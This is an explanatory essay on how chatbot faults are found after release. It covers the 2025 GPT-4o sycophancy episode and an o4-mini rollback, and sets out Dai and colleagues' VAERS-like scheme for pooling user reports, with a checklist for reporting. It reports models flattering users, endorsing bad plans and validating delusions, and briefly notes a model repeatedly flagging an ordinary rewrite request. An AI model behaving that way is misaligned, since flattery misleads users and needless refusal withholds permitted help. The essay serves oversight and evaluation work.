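A record of viral complaints also leaves out faults that never went viral. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai and colleagues argue that the sycophancy of April 2025 was unusually well suited to social media. It appeared to affect all kinds of users, so anyone could contribute an example. Examples were easy to produce, and many were funny or infuriating.

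Many serious faults have none of these advantages. One of their hypothetical examples is a program that writes up doctors' appointments and repeatedly gets pregnancy complications wrong. Few people would see the mistakes, and the clinicians who did couldn't post a patient's notes on X to prove them. Harm that builds up over weeks of conversation is just as hard to show, since each reply may look harmless alone and few strangers will read the whole exchange. The slow growth in therapy-related posts from 2024 was also undramatic from day to day.

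Claude's faults fall somewhere in between. Many people complained, but they described different symptoms, and poor code is less entertaining than a chatbot praising a plan to sell excrement. Anthropic opened its investigation about three weeks after the first reports, whereas OpenAI decided to withdraw the GPT-4o update two days after finishing its release. How quickly complaints lead to action depends on more than the number of people affected.

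Companies can also find faults without any public outcry. On 6 June 2025 OpenAI announced the rollback of an update to o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve the length of replies, but OpenAI withdrew it because its automated monitoring had detected "an increase in content flags", presumably warnings from software that looks for prohibited material.

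In the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI is rolling back an o4-mini snapshot*, one user wondered whether the problem behind the rollback explained why the model had recently kept flagging a request to rewrite its own text. The user had abandoned the conversation. We can't tell whether this was the same fault, but it shows how easily someone can treat a possible fault as a nuisance rather than something to report.

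Automated monitoring can cover far more conversations than people post, and it lets a company compare rates from week to week, but it detects only what someone has chosen to measure. OpenAI had a count of content flags in June, but none of its launch tests in April had measured sycophancy. Public posts made up for the missing measurement only because the fault happened to produce screenshots worth sharing. Monitoring and public posts can both miss a fault that nobody is measuring and that makes a dull screenshot.

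### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, a more systematic way to learn from users. People report specific bad experiences with one AI system, an organisation combines the reports over time to look for patterns, and certain patterns lead to action. When they wrote the proposal, Dai and colleagues knew of no such scheme in mainstream use for AI.

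Their main model is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The table compares it with the scheme they sketch for ChatGPT.

| | VAERS | Possible scheme for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The CDC and the FDA | OpenAI |
| Whose experiences it covers | People who received a particular vaccine | All ChatGPT users |
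| What a report contains | The brand and batch, the adverse event, and details such as age and sex | A transcript of the chat and the user's comments |
| What triggers action | More reports of a side effect than expected | Dangerous behaviour on a wide scale, such as a very sycophantic new model |
| What happens next | Further research, and warnings to those concerned | A rollback, and an inquiry into why internal tests missed the fault |

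A single report to VAERS doesn't show that a vaccine caused an illness, because the person might have fallen ill anyway, so the agencies look for side effects that people report unusually often. After COVID-19 vaccinations began, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the higher risk was mainly among younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysing the reports by age and sex from the start could have identified this group sooner.

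The complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau works differently from VAERS, the US system for reporting adverse events after vaccination. The bureau passes each complaint to the bank or other company concerned, which has to respond. The bureau doesn't itself look for patterns across the complaints, though academic researchers have found some in the same data. A chatbot company would make the same mistake if it apologised to each user who complained of flattery but never counted the complaints.

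Pooling reports can also reveal patterns that no individual could see. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, collected reports from volunteers about recommended YouTube videos they regretted watching. The reports showed that people who didn't speak English were the most seriously affected.

For chatbots, the most useful comparison may be between versions. An organiser could take the test for over-represented groups that Dai and colleagues describe in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* and apply it to the users in an A/B test. Suppose a new version handles 10% of conversations and receives 30% of the reports of sycophancy. Relative to its use, it attracts nearly four times as many reports as the old version:

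(30/10) ÷ (70/90) ≈ 3.9

If the company assigns versions at random and doesn't tell people which one they have, jokes and news stories should affect users of each version about equally. That removes much of the uncertainty that makes public posts hard to interpret, but not all of it, because people may enjoy subtle flattery and report only the blatant kind.

The proposal also covers harm that a screenshot can't show. The organisers could accept reports from users' friends and relatives, and reports about a pattern rather than one reply. Dai and colleagues give the example of someone who reports that a model has been calling their partner a "chosen one" for two weeks. The partner might never complain or see anything wrong.

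### Weaknesses of the proposal

The most basic problem is that nobody knows what share of bad experiences people will report. Some won't know the reporting scheme exists, and others won't bother to use it. Dai and colleagues suggest making assumptions about how much reporting rates can differ, or checking a subset of reports to learn about who sends them. They also point to statistical methods from other fields that estimate or correct for uneven reporting.

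People may also coordinate their reports. Angry fans already "review-bomb" films and games by posting large numbers of bad ratings, and users who missed GPT-4o could have done the same to GPT-5. The basic statistical test assumes that reports arrive independently, and a coordinated campaign would break that assumption. Dai and colleagues call the danger serious, but argue that only a working system can show how people will behave. They add that the system's designers should encourage honest reporting, for example through how they reward it.

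That reply is reasonable but incomplete. A company could at least compare each transcript with its own records, which would expose invented exchanges but not staged ones. Publishing the running totals might encourage more people to take part, but it could also lead them to copy the most common complaint, as happens on social media.

Dai and colleagues don't include privacy in their list of weaknesses, although a transcript may be the most revealing document a person could submit. Anthropic says its privacy controls made faults harder to find in 2025 because they restricted engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Reporting can solve part of this problem, because the user chooses to let someone read the conversation, but the user can't consent for the sister, employer or patient it describes.

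A company that runs the scheme knows when it released each version, can check reports against its records and can withdraw an update itself. But it may define the scheme's scope too narrowly, ignore the results or keep them secret. An independent group has less reason to hide bad news, but it can only apply pressure through the press or the courts, and it may run out of money. UberCheats, a browser extension that reviewers had praised for its scrutiny of Uber, no longer exists. Even a successful outside group may not learn whether it changed anything. YouTube, for example, responded publicly to Mozilla's study but did not say whether it had changed its recommendations.

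Dai and colleagues admit that they can't guarantee a way around these problems, and ask organisers to consider them from the start. A company could partly guard against them by publishing its trigger in advance and giving an outside body access to the totals. OpenAI overruled its testers' doubts in April 2025 because the measured results looked good. A published rule would make it harder for the company to set aside an inconvenient result without anyone noticing.

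### What a useful report of sycophancy should record

People don't have to wait for a formal scheme to make better reports. Anyone who wants to help others judge a sycophantic reply should record:

- **The whole conversation.** Include the user's first message, any attached files and the replies that came after the striking one.
- **The version and the time.** Note the model name on display, the app or API, the subscription plan, and the date and hour. Claude's faults in 2025 varied by platform and sometimes from one hour to the next.
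- **The settings.** Copy any custom instructions and note whether memory was on.
- **The purpose of the message.** Say whether it was sincere, a joke or a test.
- **What was wrong with the reply.** Distinguish excessive praise from agreement with a false claim, support for a bad plan or validation of a delusion, and explain what a better reply would have said.
- **The number of attempts.** Keep the acceptable replies as well as the bad one.
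- **A rough denominator.** "Three times in about 40 requests for advice this month" is much more useful than "constantly".
- **Earlier exposure.** Say whether the user had already seen similar complaints, which helps others judge whether the report is independent.
- **The course of the problem.** If it developed over weeks, give the date when someone first noticed it, and say whether the report comes from the user or from someone close to them.
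- **The consequences.** Record whether the user believed the reply or acted on it, so that those who read the report can separate an annoyance from an emergency.
- **Permission.** State who may read the transcript and whether they may publish it, and remove details that identify other people.
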